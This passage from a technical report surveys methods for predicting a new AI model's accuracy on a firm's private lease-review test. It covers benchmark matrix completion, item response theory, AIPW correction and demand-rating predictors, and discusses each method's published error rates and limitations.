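BenchPress predicted scores less accurately on benchmarks where models' scores varied widely, where few models had scores, or where no other benchmark was closely correlated. Removing all the benchmarks in the same category as the one being predicted made no detectable difference. A public legal benchmark therefore may not be the best predictor of scores on the firm's lease test. A benchmark on any subject is useful if models' scores on it have correlated with their scores on the lease test, which the firm can check only with results from older models.

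Errors varied even more between models. The error for the hardest model to predict was about 40 times the error for the easiest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were easier to predict than others, and stronger models were easier than weaker ones. Predictions were also more accurate when the model had many known scores, when the table contained another model with a very similar profile, and when the other models were recent. A firm using a small model specially trained on contracts would probably have none of these advantages.

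Zeng and Papailiopoulos used such factors to estimate how reliable each prediction was. They trained a small neural network to predict the size of each error from the amount of related data in the table and how much different prediction methods disagreed. Among the fifth of predictions with the smallest predicted errors, the median error was 1.8 points. A firm could use these estimates to decide when to distrust a prediction, but predictions for a new private test with results from only a few older models are unlikely to be in that fifth.

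### Less favourable tests

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, tried to predict scores from an earlier BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, and did much worse. The paper measures success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, for which 5,452 models had complete results, five well-chosen subjects predicted the rest with an R² of 0.92. On the BenchPress table, five benchmarks chosen by the same method reached 0.05 and five random ones reached 0.12, a difference that was not significant. Smola attributes the failure to gaps in the table, which leave too few models with scores on the same benchmarks to estimate how the benchmarks are related.

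*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) used the same table and gave the prediction methods up to 15 scores per model. It measured root-mean-square error in units of each benchmark's standard deviation. The best method still had an error of 0.91. The other, a simpler method like Smola's, had an error of 1.18, about the same as guessing each benchmark's average.

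These results are compatible with a median error of 4.6 points. The table was smaller, and the methods had to place a new model using only a few of its scores, whereas BenchPress was given half or more of them in its main test. The error measures also differ, since squaring gives a few large misses heavy weight, while a median would be the same whether the worst tenth of predictions were off by 15 points or by 50. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the median because a few large misses would dominate a mean, which makes sense for describing typical accuracy over thousands of cells. But the firm has one cell, and it would want to know how bad a miss could be. BenchPress's 90% prediction intervals, of a type explained in the section on conformal prediction, are about 27 points wide.

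Smola also found that benchmarks chosen without considering a particular group of tasks predicted scores on those tasks no better than randomly chosen benchmarks did. The public benchmarks that best summarise other public benchmarks may therefore be a poor choice for predicting a model's score on a firm's own task. Scores were also usually harder to predict for models from a family absent from the data.

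### From public benchmarks to a firm's leases

BenchPress can't predict a score on a benchmark that no model has taken. The new model's public scores show how it compares with other models, but not whether a typical model gets 60% or 95% of the firm's leases right. To find that out, the firm has to run older models on its own test. (Predicting from a description of the task is a separate approach, with its own experiments.)

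An experiment by Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggests how many older models' scores on a benchmark are needed to predict a new model's score. They took 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each, hid all but a few of each benchmark's scores, and predicted the hidden ones. The median error was 5.8 points with 5 models' scores left, 5.0 with 10, and 4.7 with 20. Going from 5 to 10 models thus gave most of the improvement, at least on popular benchmarks and with the rest of the score table intact.

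Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, ran a harder test that was closer to the firm's situation. They used 18 tasks in mathematics, translation, medicine and law, five of them legal, and excluded all other models from the developer of the model they were predicting. With 10 models in the table and half the cells filled, a method like BenchPress had a mean absolute error of 13.9 points. With 93 models, the error was 10.5 points, still higher than the 9.2 from scoring eight answers per task. A method that also compared the wording of the models' answers had an error of 12.0 points with 10 models, so a firm that tests older models should keep their answers as well as their scores.

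If the firm tests every model on the same 40 leases, a lawyer has to work out the right answers only once. Running the new model on those leases then takes little extra work and gives a direct estimate, so a prediction saves work mainly when running the new model is expensive, when the firm's security rules don't yet allow it, or when there are many new models to compare. The prediction is also less certain because each older model's score comes from only 40 leases and has an uncertainty of about 7 points. Since every model was tested on the same leases, an unusually easy or hard set would raise or lower all of their scores, and the prediction with them. Testing more models on the same leases wouldn't correct for that.

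The published error rates may not apply to a lease test, because public benchmarks aren't a random sample of work. Of the 133 benchmarks in the BenchPress table, 70 cover agent tasks, mathematics or coding, and none is categorized as legal. Developers also choose which scores to publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could test their predictions only by hiding published scores, so the errors for the 77% of cells that were empty are unknown. When they added back the rarely reported models and benchmarks, the median error rose only to 4.9 points. This is reassuring about obscure public benchmarks, but it doesn't show how accurate the predictions would be for a firm's private documents.

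That step also changes the test setup. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the software used to run a benchmark can shift a score by more than 5 points, and chance variation between runs can shift it by 1 to 3. Some of the 4.6-point error therefore comes from inconsistent public scores rather than a weakness of the method. A firm that tests all of its older models with the same prompt and software avoids some of that noise in its own scores, but the public scores would still contain it.

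Finally, predicting the score of a model stronger than everything in the table requires extrapolation. The newest model in the test of new releases was GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and current models are much stronger. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for the newest third of their models less accurately from the oldest third alone than from the middle third. They consider observational scaling laws better suited to cases where only weaker models are available for comparison. A firm faces this problem if its old results come from models two years out of date.

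### When a rough figure is enough

Zeng and Papailiopoulos aim only to predict a model's score roughly, which they argue is enough to decide whether to run an evaluation. For that purpose, an error of 5 or even 10 points is often acceptable. If the firm needs 95% of its termination clauses right and the prediction is 79%, it's probably not worth having a lawyer spend an afternoon testing the model. If the firm needs 80%, the prediction is too close to that threshold to decide, and the firm has to run the test.

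A rough prediction can also narrow a list of candidates. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92% of the time, compared with 84% for all pairs, including near-ties. A firm with twenty candidates and good test data on older models could use such a ranking to choose a few to test on real leases. If the ranking is wrong, the firm may miss a better model, but it will still have checked the answers of the model it chooses.

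## Experiments with item response theory

BenchPress uses only whole benchmark scores, while item response theory uses the answers to individual questions. Psychologists developed this family of statistical models for human exams. The models predict whether a test-taker will answer an item correctly from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. If the firm knew how hard each of its leases was on the same scale as the public items, it could estimate a new model's ability from its public answers and predict its result on each lease.

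### The two-parameter model

Let p be the chance of a right answer. The odds are p / (1 − p), so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Their logarithm is the logit that BenchPress uses for scores. It can take any value, so a straight-line formula for it never produces an impossible chance. The two-parameter model makes the log-odds proportional to the distance between the test-taker's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

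log( p / (1 − p) ) = a(θ − b)

Taking exponentials of both sides and solving for p gives the logistic function of a(θ − b):

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success, because the exponent is zero when ability equals difficulty. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. A model whose ability is half a unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if the discrimination is 2, but only 56% if it is 0.5.

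The scale has no natural zero. Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. They fix the scale by pulling the mean of the abilities toward 0 and their standard deviation toward 1.

To fit the item response model, researchers need a table with a row for each older model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make this table most probable. It calculates the table's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the individual results, which is correct only if, once a model's ability is known, its result on one item carries no information about its result on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026)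 lists common violations of this assumption, such as items that paraphrase each other or depend on the same passage. Leases written from the same landlord's template would also violate it.

A three-parameter version adds a floor to the chance of a correct answer, because even a very weak model is right about a quarter of the time on a question with four options. A four-parameter version also allows a ceiling below 100%. Land and Bikel used the ceiling to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks, because strong models keep "failing" an item whose key is wrong. A panel of strong models judged that 95% of the 200 items their method ranked as most suspicious had a wrong key. The two-parameter version cannot represent such an item, so it treats the mistake as difficulty or low discrimination. If the firm's lawyer marked a lease wrongly, for example, that lease would look very hard.

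### Two models and three leases

Suppose we estimate item parameters for the firm's leases and get the invented values below for three of them. Models A and B both got the first two right, but only B got the third right.

| Lease | Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance for A (ability 0.27) | Chance for B (ability 1.17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in one passage | 1 | −1 | 78% | 90% |
| Clause amended later | 1 | 0 | 57% | 76% |
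| Amendment on a poor scan | 2 | 1 | 19% | 58% |

The abilities in the table come from the answers. A model that gets everything right would have an infinite ability if the answers were the only evidence, so the calculation also assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable ability then satisfies

θ = sum over items of a(u − p)

where u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the chance of a right answer at ability θ. After two right answers, both models have an estimated ability of 0.54. A model of that ability has a 29% chance on the third lease. B's right answer raises its estimate by 0.63, to 1.17, while A's wrong answer lowers its estimate by only 0.27, because a wrong answer was the likelier result. If the third lease had been as easy as the first, with a discrimination of 2, a right answer would have raised the estimate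 from 0.54 to just 0.60.

In this formula, a model's answers affect its ability estimate only through the total discrimination of the items it got right. Difficulty therefore doesn't affect how two models compare if they took the same items. A model that missed only the first lease would get the same ability estimate as one that missed only the second, although the first is easier.

### Which items tell the most

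Each answer contributes a(u − p) to the equation above. The variance of that contribution is the item's Fisher information, which measures how much an answer can be expected to narrow the ability estimate. Since u is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), and

information = a²p(1 − p)

An item provides the most information when p is 50%. An answer that was nearly certain in advance changes the ability estimate little, and about five items with a 95% chance of success provide as much information as one with an even chance. Information adds up over items, and the variance of an unbiased ability estimate can't be smaller than 1 divided by the total. For model B, the third lease provides 78% of the three leases' total information. Even with the bell-curve assumption, the standard error of B's estimated ability is about 0.67, so three leases hardly distinguish B from A.

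An adaptive test repeatedly asks the item with the most information at the current ability estimate, then updates the estimate. Earlier work on language models used fixed sets of items. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) grouped items with similar parameters and picked representatives of each group, about 100 per benchmark, while the later metabench kept the most informative items. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) made the choice adaptive in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted item parameters to the answers of 102 models and followed six other models through training. With 10 items per benchmark, their method predicted a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill with an average error of 10 places, compared with 20 places for accuracy on a random sample. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places. The adaptive test also avoided nearly all items with wrong answer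 keys, because these tend to have low discrimination.

An adaptive test selects items that each model has about an even chance of answering correctly, so a weak model and a strong one may both get half of them right. The share of right answers therefore can't be used to estimate accuracy. Only the ability estimates can be compared across models, and the firm still has to convert them into accuracy on leases.

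### From ability to accuracy on a task

The predicted accuracy on a task is the average of p over the task's items. If half of the firm's leases are like the first in the table, 30% are like the second and 20% are like the third, the prediction is 60% for model A and 79% for model B. If a new client brings more poor scans, the firm can recalculate without further testing. This method is more flexible than reweighting category scores because it also works for mixes of items that no benchmark contains. However, it requires a difficulty and a discrimination for each kind of lease.

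A single ability also makes a strong assumption. If B's ability is higher than A's, B must have the better chance on every item, whether it is a lease or a geometry problem. Models with several abilities drop this assumption, much as BenchPress does for whole benchmarks with its two factors. Each item gets a loading k, or weight, for each ability:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + … − b)

Choosing informative items is harder with several abilities, because an answer may provide a lot of information about one ability and none about another. The information for each item is then a matrix, with an entry for each pair of abilities.

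### The WILD study

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a model predicts a new AI model's accuracy on tasks it hasn't attempted. They ran 65 AI models from 26 organisations on 109,564 items, which make up 163 tasks from 27 datasets, and named the collection WILD. Every AI model answered every item through the same software, so WILD avoids the gaps and inconsistent setups of public score tables.

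A single factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation in WILD. The researchers used three abilities, including a general one that counts for every item. They split the models at random into 55 for fitting and 10 for testing, and repeated this 20 times. For each test model, the method used its answers to a few items from 16 tasks to predict its accuracy on 112 other tasks. The items were chosen one at a time, each being the one expected to narrow the predictions for those tasks the most.

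The mean absolute error on the 112 tasks was under 7 percentage points after 16 items and under 6 after 128, so eight times as many answers improved the predictions by only about a point. Some of the remaining error is noise in the measured accuracies, since the researchers checked each prediction against the model's results on 128 reserved items from the task. If a model's true accuracy is 75%, its measured accuracy on 128 items is off by 3 points on average, so even a perfect prediction would appear to have that error.

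Some items use far more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than others. For GPT-4o, an item about faulty tables took 60 times as many as a question about world religions. When Krumdick and colleagues selected items by expected information divided by expected token use, the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points fell from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Selecting the items that used the fewest tokens worked much worse, because their answers weren't informative enough.

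The main alternative was ridge regression, which predicts a task's accuracy as a weighted sum of the answers and penalises large weights. It needs a separate formula for every target task. When each method worked from a fixed set of items, regression overtook item response theory at 1,024 items. Three abilities are easier to estimate than hundreds of weights when there are few answers, but when there are many, three are probably too few to describe everything that affects a particular task.

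Some tasks and models were also harder to predict than the average suggests. SQuAD, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, remained difficult to predict even after 128 items, and it resembles lease extraction more than most of the other tasks do. The hardest model to predict was a small one specialised in mathematics. WILD's law questions are multiple-choice exam questions, and all its tasks are fairly short, with answers that are either right or wrong.

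Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models, which cost more to run and have extra settings such as how long to think, out of the main analysis for those reasons. The strongest models in WILD are from the same generation as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a small additional test, the researchers predicted the results of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eight tasks, and the predictions were not significantly less accurate when the model's reasoning was on. That is encouraging, but the test covered only one model, and the leading models of late 2026 all reason.

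### Where the item parameters came from

The 112 tasks were new to the test models, but all 55 fitting models had answered the items in them, and the difficulties, discriminations and loadings came from those answers. The experiment therefore tests how well the method predicts a new model's performance on a test that many other models have taken. As with BenchPress, the firm would first have to run older models on its leases, and here it would also need to keep the result for every lease.

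Results from ten older models would give only a rough estimate of each lease's difficulty. Even if the models' abilities were known exactly and were all close to the lease's difficulty, the standard error would be about 0.6 for a lease with a discrimination of 1. With 55 models it would be about 0.3. These errors partly cancel when the firm averages over many leases. But if all ten models get a lease right, or all get it wrong, its difficulty has no finite estimate. In those cases, Krumdick and colleagues predicted that the new model would do the same as the others. On an easy lease test, that could apply to most of the leases. If no model has been tested on a lease, its difficulty has to be predicted from its text instead.

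If the firm does have the older results, item response theory can improve on its 40 labels. Krumdick and colleagues also tested the simpler case in which a new model answers some items from a task and the method predicts its accuracy on the rest of the same task:

| Items answered | Item response theory, three abilities | Average of the answers, shrunk toward other models |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.5 points | 8.5 points |
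| 32 | 4.6 points | 6.4 points |
| 64 | 3.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 128 | 3.4 points | 4.1 points |

The advantage is useful at 32 items but small at 128. These figures also depend on having 55 older models to learn from and on the new model being similar to them.

### When the new model is stronger

The last condition often fails, because firms usually test a new model hoping it is better than the old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, examined this case by comparing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. Each method estimated a new model's score on the whole benchmark from the model's answers to 50 items.

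In one experiment, the older models were a random 75% of all models and the new ones were the other 25%. In another, the older models were the worst half and the new ones were the best 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points, with results for 200 items as well as 50:

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar, 200 | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
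| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample, regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* method | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW (described below) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

On average, among similar models, drawing items at random and fitting a ridge regression to the older models' results reduced the error by 37% compared with the plain average. This approach beat most methods that choose items carefully. Searching through 10,000 random samples for the best one raised the reduction only to 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of items matters much less than learning how results on the sample relate to the full score.

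For stronger models, the same regression had almost three times the error of the plain average. Of the ten alternatives, only AIPW had a smaller average error than counting the right answers.

The regression probably fails because it moves predictions toward the older models' average. This helps with similar models, since a high score on 50 items is partly luck. Suppose the average is 60% and each extra point on the sample adds 0.6 points to the prediction. A model that scores 65% on the sample gets a prediction of 63%, which is sensible if most models score around 60%. But a much better model that scores 90% gets a prediction of only 78%. This error is bias, so adding items does little to remove it. In the experiment, quadrupling the number of items reduced the regression's error from 13.6 to 11.1 points, while the error of the plain average fell by more than half.

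Item response theory did much better than regression here. The *tinyBenchmarks* method was only 0.1 points worse than the plain average at 50 items, perhaps because it keeps the real results for the items the model has answered and predicts only the others. Item response theory has trouble with the hardest items. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a fit gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that no older model has solved. A stronger model will solve some of these items, but the old results don't show which ones. The researchers recommend refitting regularly with results from newer models.

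Zhang and colleagues also measured how much more often each new model was right or wrong on the same items as the older models than chance would produce, given their accuracies. For nearly every method except the plain average, prediction errors were larger when this similarity was lower. A model could therefore be hard to predict without being stronger than the older ones, for example because its developer trained it in an unusual way.

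### Correcting the plain average

The exception, AIPW, stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting, a technique that statisticians use for missing data. It starts with the plain average and uses predictions only to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample:

estimate = average result on the sample + (average prediction for all items − average prediction for the sample)

Suppose the firm has older models' results on 400 leases and has run the new model on a random 40, of which it got 75% right. A regression uses the older results to predict the new model's chance of getting each lease right. The predictions average 78% for the 40 leases and 74% for all 400, which suggests that the 40 were a little easier than the rest. The estimate for all 400 is therefore 75 + (74 − 78) = 71%. If the regression's predictions were 10 points too low for every lease, both averages would fall by 10 points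 and the estimate would still be 71%. If the predictions carried no information, the two averages would be about equal and the estimate would be about 75%, the new model's plain average on the 40.

AIPW protects against the bias of ordinary regression, but how much it reduces error depends on how accurate the predictions are. For a small sample from a large benchmark, the variance falls by at most the square of the correlation between predictions and results. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the variance by at most 25% and the standard error by at most 13%. In the experiments with 50 items, AIPW reduced the error by an average of 30% for similar models and 13% for stronger ones. For the stronger models, it beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks. With 200 items, it reduced the error for stronger models by only 2%.

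*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) adds the same kind of correction to predictions from a factor model, and uses earlier answers to choose each question. Its confidence intervals remain valid even if the factor model is wrong. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to intervals that are updated as answers arrive.

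Running more items is an alternative to these methods. Zhang and colleagues write that the plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many items, even among similar models. Their average errors support this for stronger models, where the plain average had an error of 3.1 points with 100 items and AIPW had 4.0 with 50. They don't quite support it among similar models, where the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 items and the best method had 2.7 with 50.

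For the lease firm, AIPW has the same drawback as BenchPress. To grade the older models, the firm needs the lawyer's correct answers for all 400 leases, and with those it could usually just run the new model on all 400 and grade it directly.

### How far the studies conflict

Krumdick and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues mean different things by extrapolation, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether prediction works on unfamiliar cases. In WILD, the tasks were new to the test models, but those models were drawn at random from the same group as the fitting models. Zhang and colleagues kept the benchmark the same and made the models stronger. Both studies find that older results help with a new model of a familiar kind. Apart from the small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither tests a stronger model on a task it hasn't attempted, which is the case the firm most wants to know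 about.

The two studies differ on which method is best for a single benchmark. Regression beat the *tinyBenchmarks* method at 50 items in one study, and item response theory beat regression at 32 and 64 items in the other. But Krumdick and colleagues used a different version of item response theory, with items selected by the method itself, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

A bigger dispute is whether the test with stronger models is realistic. Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, call it an artificial stress test, because new models are not all better than every old one. They split 424 models by date instead, learning from those published before 13 January 2024 to predict the later ones. Their method picks the questions on which the older models disagree most, then compares the new model's pattern of answers with those of the older models. With 100 questions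 from MMLU, its error was 1.1 points, compared with 3.5 for a plain average and 2.1 to 3.3 for versions of *tinyBenchmarks*. The method ranked models as accurately with the date split as with a random split. However, it needs the model's probability for each answer option, which rules out free-text work such as lease extraction.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, also split models by date and got the opposite result. On newer models, *tinyBenchmarks* had an average error of 2.3 points and a plain random sample had 2.0. Every method that learned from older models' answers to choose representative items or predict scores did worse than the plain sample, except their own, which had an error of 1.7 points. Their method draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few older models score closest to their overall averages. Smola likewise found that the newest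 models in one collection were harder to predict than randomly chosen ones, whichever benchmarks the prediction used.

The number of older models may explain much of the difference. Rubinstein and colleagues had 382, while the main experiments of Ling and colleagues used five. With five, *tinyBenchmarks* did worse than the plain sample on text benchmarks even without a split by date. The correlation between the ranking *DISCO* predicted and the true one fell from 0.99 with all 382 older models to 0.84 with 30 and 0.79 with 10. A firm that has run ten older models on its leases is much closer to the conditions in which the plain average did better, so 30 right out of 40 is still its safer starting point.

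## Experiments that predict success on questions no model has answered

Item response theory can't convert a new model's ability into a chance of success on a lease if no older model has been run on it, because the lease's difficulty and discrimination are unknown. Researchers have tried to address this by rating how demanding each item is, predicting an item's properties from its text, or forecasting a score from a description of the task.

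### Rating what an item demands

Psychologists' linear logistic test model, which Fischer published in 1973, treats an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of its observable features, such as the number of steps in a calculation. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to language models. Its method, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), has 18 rubrics that each rate an item from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as scanning a text, verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely it is that the item has appeared online or in print) and volume (how long the work takes a competent person). A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

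The researchers wanted a level 4 in one rubric to be about as demanding as a level 4 in another. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(level − 1) can solve an item, so about one in 1,000 can solve a level 4 item. They haven't yet checked this against real populations.

GPT-4o rated the items using a description of each level and three example items. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items per rubric and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good. Each set of 50 ratings took a person 30 to 60 minutes. At that speed, rating the firm's 40 leases by hand on all 18 rubrics would take 7 to 14 hours, which is probably longer than marking the model's answers would take. The method is therefore practical only with an automatic rater.

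Zhou and colleagues rated the demands of 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and ran 15 models on them. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they took the items at each level of that scale, left out any that were rated higher on another scale, and calculated the share the model got right. They then fitted a falling S-shaped curve to these shares. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%. On the scale for knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3, based on 3,785 items.

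The model got 62% of those items right. If someone repeated the 699 hardest ones 500 times, its average would fall below 40%, but the share it got right at each demand level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. Differences in demands can also explain why one model's scores vary so much between benchmarks that supposedly test the same thing. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, both tests of mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in three kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item requires levels 2, 1 and 0 of these, while a typical OlymMATH Hard item requires about 4 and sometimes 5.

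### One lease, step by step

Suppose a lease has its termination clause on page 12 and an amendment on page 58 that changes the notice period. The rater reads the lease and the instructions and might give these levels (invented for illustration):

| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | 3 | Two short passages in a long document |
| Identifying relevant information | 3 | The amendment replaces part of the clause |
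| Verbal comprehension | 3 | Legal wording |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | One rule overrides another |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 3 | This scale includes law |
| Volume | 3 | A lawyer needs some time to read it |
| Social cognition | 0 | Nobody's beliefs or intentions matter |

The lease gets a level on each of the other scales too, and the chance of a wrong guess is close to 100%. All 19 numbers go into a random forest, a program that averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts items into small groups of similar items by a series of questions, such as whether the attention level is above 2. One tree might place the lease in a group of rated benchmark items where the model got 70% right, and another in a group where it got 82% right. If the average over all the trees is 76%, the model's predicted chance of success on this lease is 76%. The firm repeats this for every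 lease in the folder and averages the predictions to get a synthetic estimate of local accuracy.

The forest doesn't use the ability profile, which is used to explain failures. It learns from only one model's results, so the firm has to run the new model on the rated public items but doesn't need any older model's results on its leases.

### Familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues compared the forest with two other predictors. One was a forest that used the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the words' meanings. The other was LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model that they trained to predict success from the question's text. They tested all three on new items from familiar tasks, and on tasks and whole benchmarks that they had left out of the training data.

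They measured ranking by AUROC, another name for AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. They measured calibration, or whether the predicted chances match the actual success rates, by sorting the predictions into ten bins of equal width. In each bin, they compared the average prediction with the share of right answers, then averaged the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones, from the 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, which has the same title:

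| Test | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items, familiar tasks: AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Calibration error | 1.1 points | 3.2 points | 4.3 points |
| New tasks: AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Calibration error | 2.2 points | 4.7 points | 7.5 points |
| New benchmarks: AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| Calibration error | 3.7 points | 11.4 points | 12.1 points |

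The trained language model ranked items as well as the ratings did on familiar tasks, but the ratings did better on unfamiliar ones, probably because the other predictors had learned features of the wording that don't carry over. The word embeddings ranked items slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks.

A firm's leases are most like a new benchmark, so the last two rows are the most relevant. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and only 0.68 to 0.73 for the six reasoning models. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives a more favourable figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the paper, however, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and an AUROC isn't a percentage of correct predictions.

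Current leading models all reason, so the lower range is probably closer to what a firm would get. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of very hard items. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model they tested, got 84% of the items right. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger and would presumably fail even fewer, so the forest would have few failures to train on. The researchers also think that 63 tasks cover too few combinations of demands. They expect, but haven't tested, that wider coverage would make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks.

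### What the ratings could miss

One objection is that the general demands these scales measure may not be what makes a particular user's work hard. Two leases with the same 19 demand levels get the same prediction, even if one is clean text and the other a poor scan. None of the scales covers damaged text or missing pages. Typos lowered accuracy in an experiment described earlier, but they would probably leave most demand levels unchanged.

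The rater can also make the same mistake as the model being assessed. If GPT-4o overlooks the amendment on page 58, it will rate the lease as simple, and a model that also overlooks the amendment will fail despite a high predicted chance of success. GPT-4o's agreement with human raters is only weak evidence against this, because the people rated benchmark questions, not long files in which the difficulty is easy to overlook.

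Zhou and colleagues also chose items that are easy to mark. They left out tasks with several valid answers and dropped about 12% of the remaining items because two automatic graders didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. The firm can't make the same exclusions, because a termination clause has many acceptable summaries and the firm has to handle even the leases on which its lawyers disagree.

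The results on new benchmarks are the best answer to the objection. If the ratings described only superficial features, they would have failed on these benchmarks, as the word embeddings did. But these benchmarks were still published tests that had passed the same selection, so the results provide little evidence about scans, side letters or a strict lawyer.

The firm can use its 40 marked leases to look for demands that the ratings leave out. If the ten leases the model got wrong have much the same ratings as the thirty it got right, the ratings are probably missing something, and reading the ten may show what. The firm could then write its own rubric for the missing demand, such as handling terms spread over several documents. But the forest would need marked results at several levels of that demand to learn how it affects success.

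### Learning an item's properties from its text

Instead of using rubrics that people have written, a program can learn which features of a text matter. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, turned each question into an embedding and trained a small neural network to convert it into a few item properties, φ₁, φ₂ and so on. The chance of a right answer then follows from

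log( p / (1 − p) ) = α + u₁φ₁ + u₂φ₂ + …

where α is the model's baseline on that kind of test and the u's are its abilities. As soon as the network has learned to calculate the φ's, it can do so for a question that no model has answered.

The researchers used 11 groups of questions, on subjects such as mathematics and facts from Wikipedia, with between 436 and 29,407 questions each. They trained a predictor on 80% of one group, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on the other groups. They calculated AUC for ranking models on a single question and for ranking questions for a single model. In both cases, AUC measures how often a correct answer had a higher predicted chance of success than an incorrect one. Both AUCs were high within a group. Across groups, the AUC for ranking models sometimes stayed high, but the AUC for ranking questions fell much closer to 0.5, which is chance level.

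A buyer choosing between models could use the first kind of ranking, although it may partly reflect that better models are better at most things. The firm needs the second kind to find out which leases a chosen model will get wrong, but that kind didn't transfer. The published figures are also higher than the typical result, because each is the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of the models or questions exceeded. Shang and colleagues warn against using such predictions in place of testing on representative data.

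*Beyond Scores* had more success within mathematics, where it predicted results on one benchmark from another. Its researchers used a language model to list which of 35 expert-reviewed mathematical abilities, such as algebra or multi-step problem solving, each question requires. The paper's results section gives an average AUC across benchmarks of 0.77 to 0.81, although the range in its abstract, cited earlier, extends to 0.86.

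The comparison methods in that study had little chance of doing well. The researchers gave every unseen item the same default difficulty and discrimination, so an item response model with a single ability scored exactly 0.5, the same as overall accuracy. Beating 0.5 therefore shows only that the list of required abilities carries some information. A predictor based on question length might have beaten 0.5 too.

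The default difficulty also makes the predictions too high if the second benchmark requires the same abilities as the first but is much harder, because the predictions stay the same. *Beyond Scores* reports only AUC, which doesn't detect this error.

### Why a good ranking can give the wrong average

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose 60 of 100 leases have the clause in one passage and the other 40 have amendments. A predictor gives the first kind a 95% chance of success and the second kind 80%, for an average of 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89%. If the model actually gets 85% of the first kind right and 60% of the second, its accuracy is 75%. The AUC is 0.66, and it would be the same if the predictor had given the correct chances of 85% and 60%. A predictor that gives every lease a 75% chance has the right average but an AUC of 0.5.

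In the ADeLe results for new benchmarks, too, the model with the highest AUROC, GPT-4o at 0.83, had the largest calibration error of the 15 models, 5.8 points. For o1, the AUROC was only 0.71 but the calibration error was 1.5 points. The predictions for o1 would have been more useful to a firm estimating overall accuracy, and those for GPT-4o to a firm deciding which items to check.

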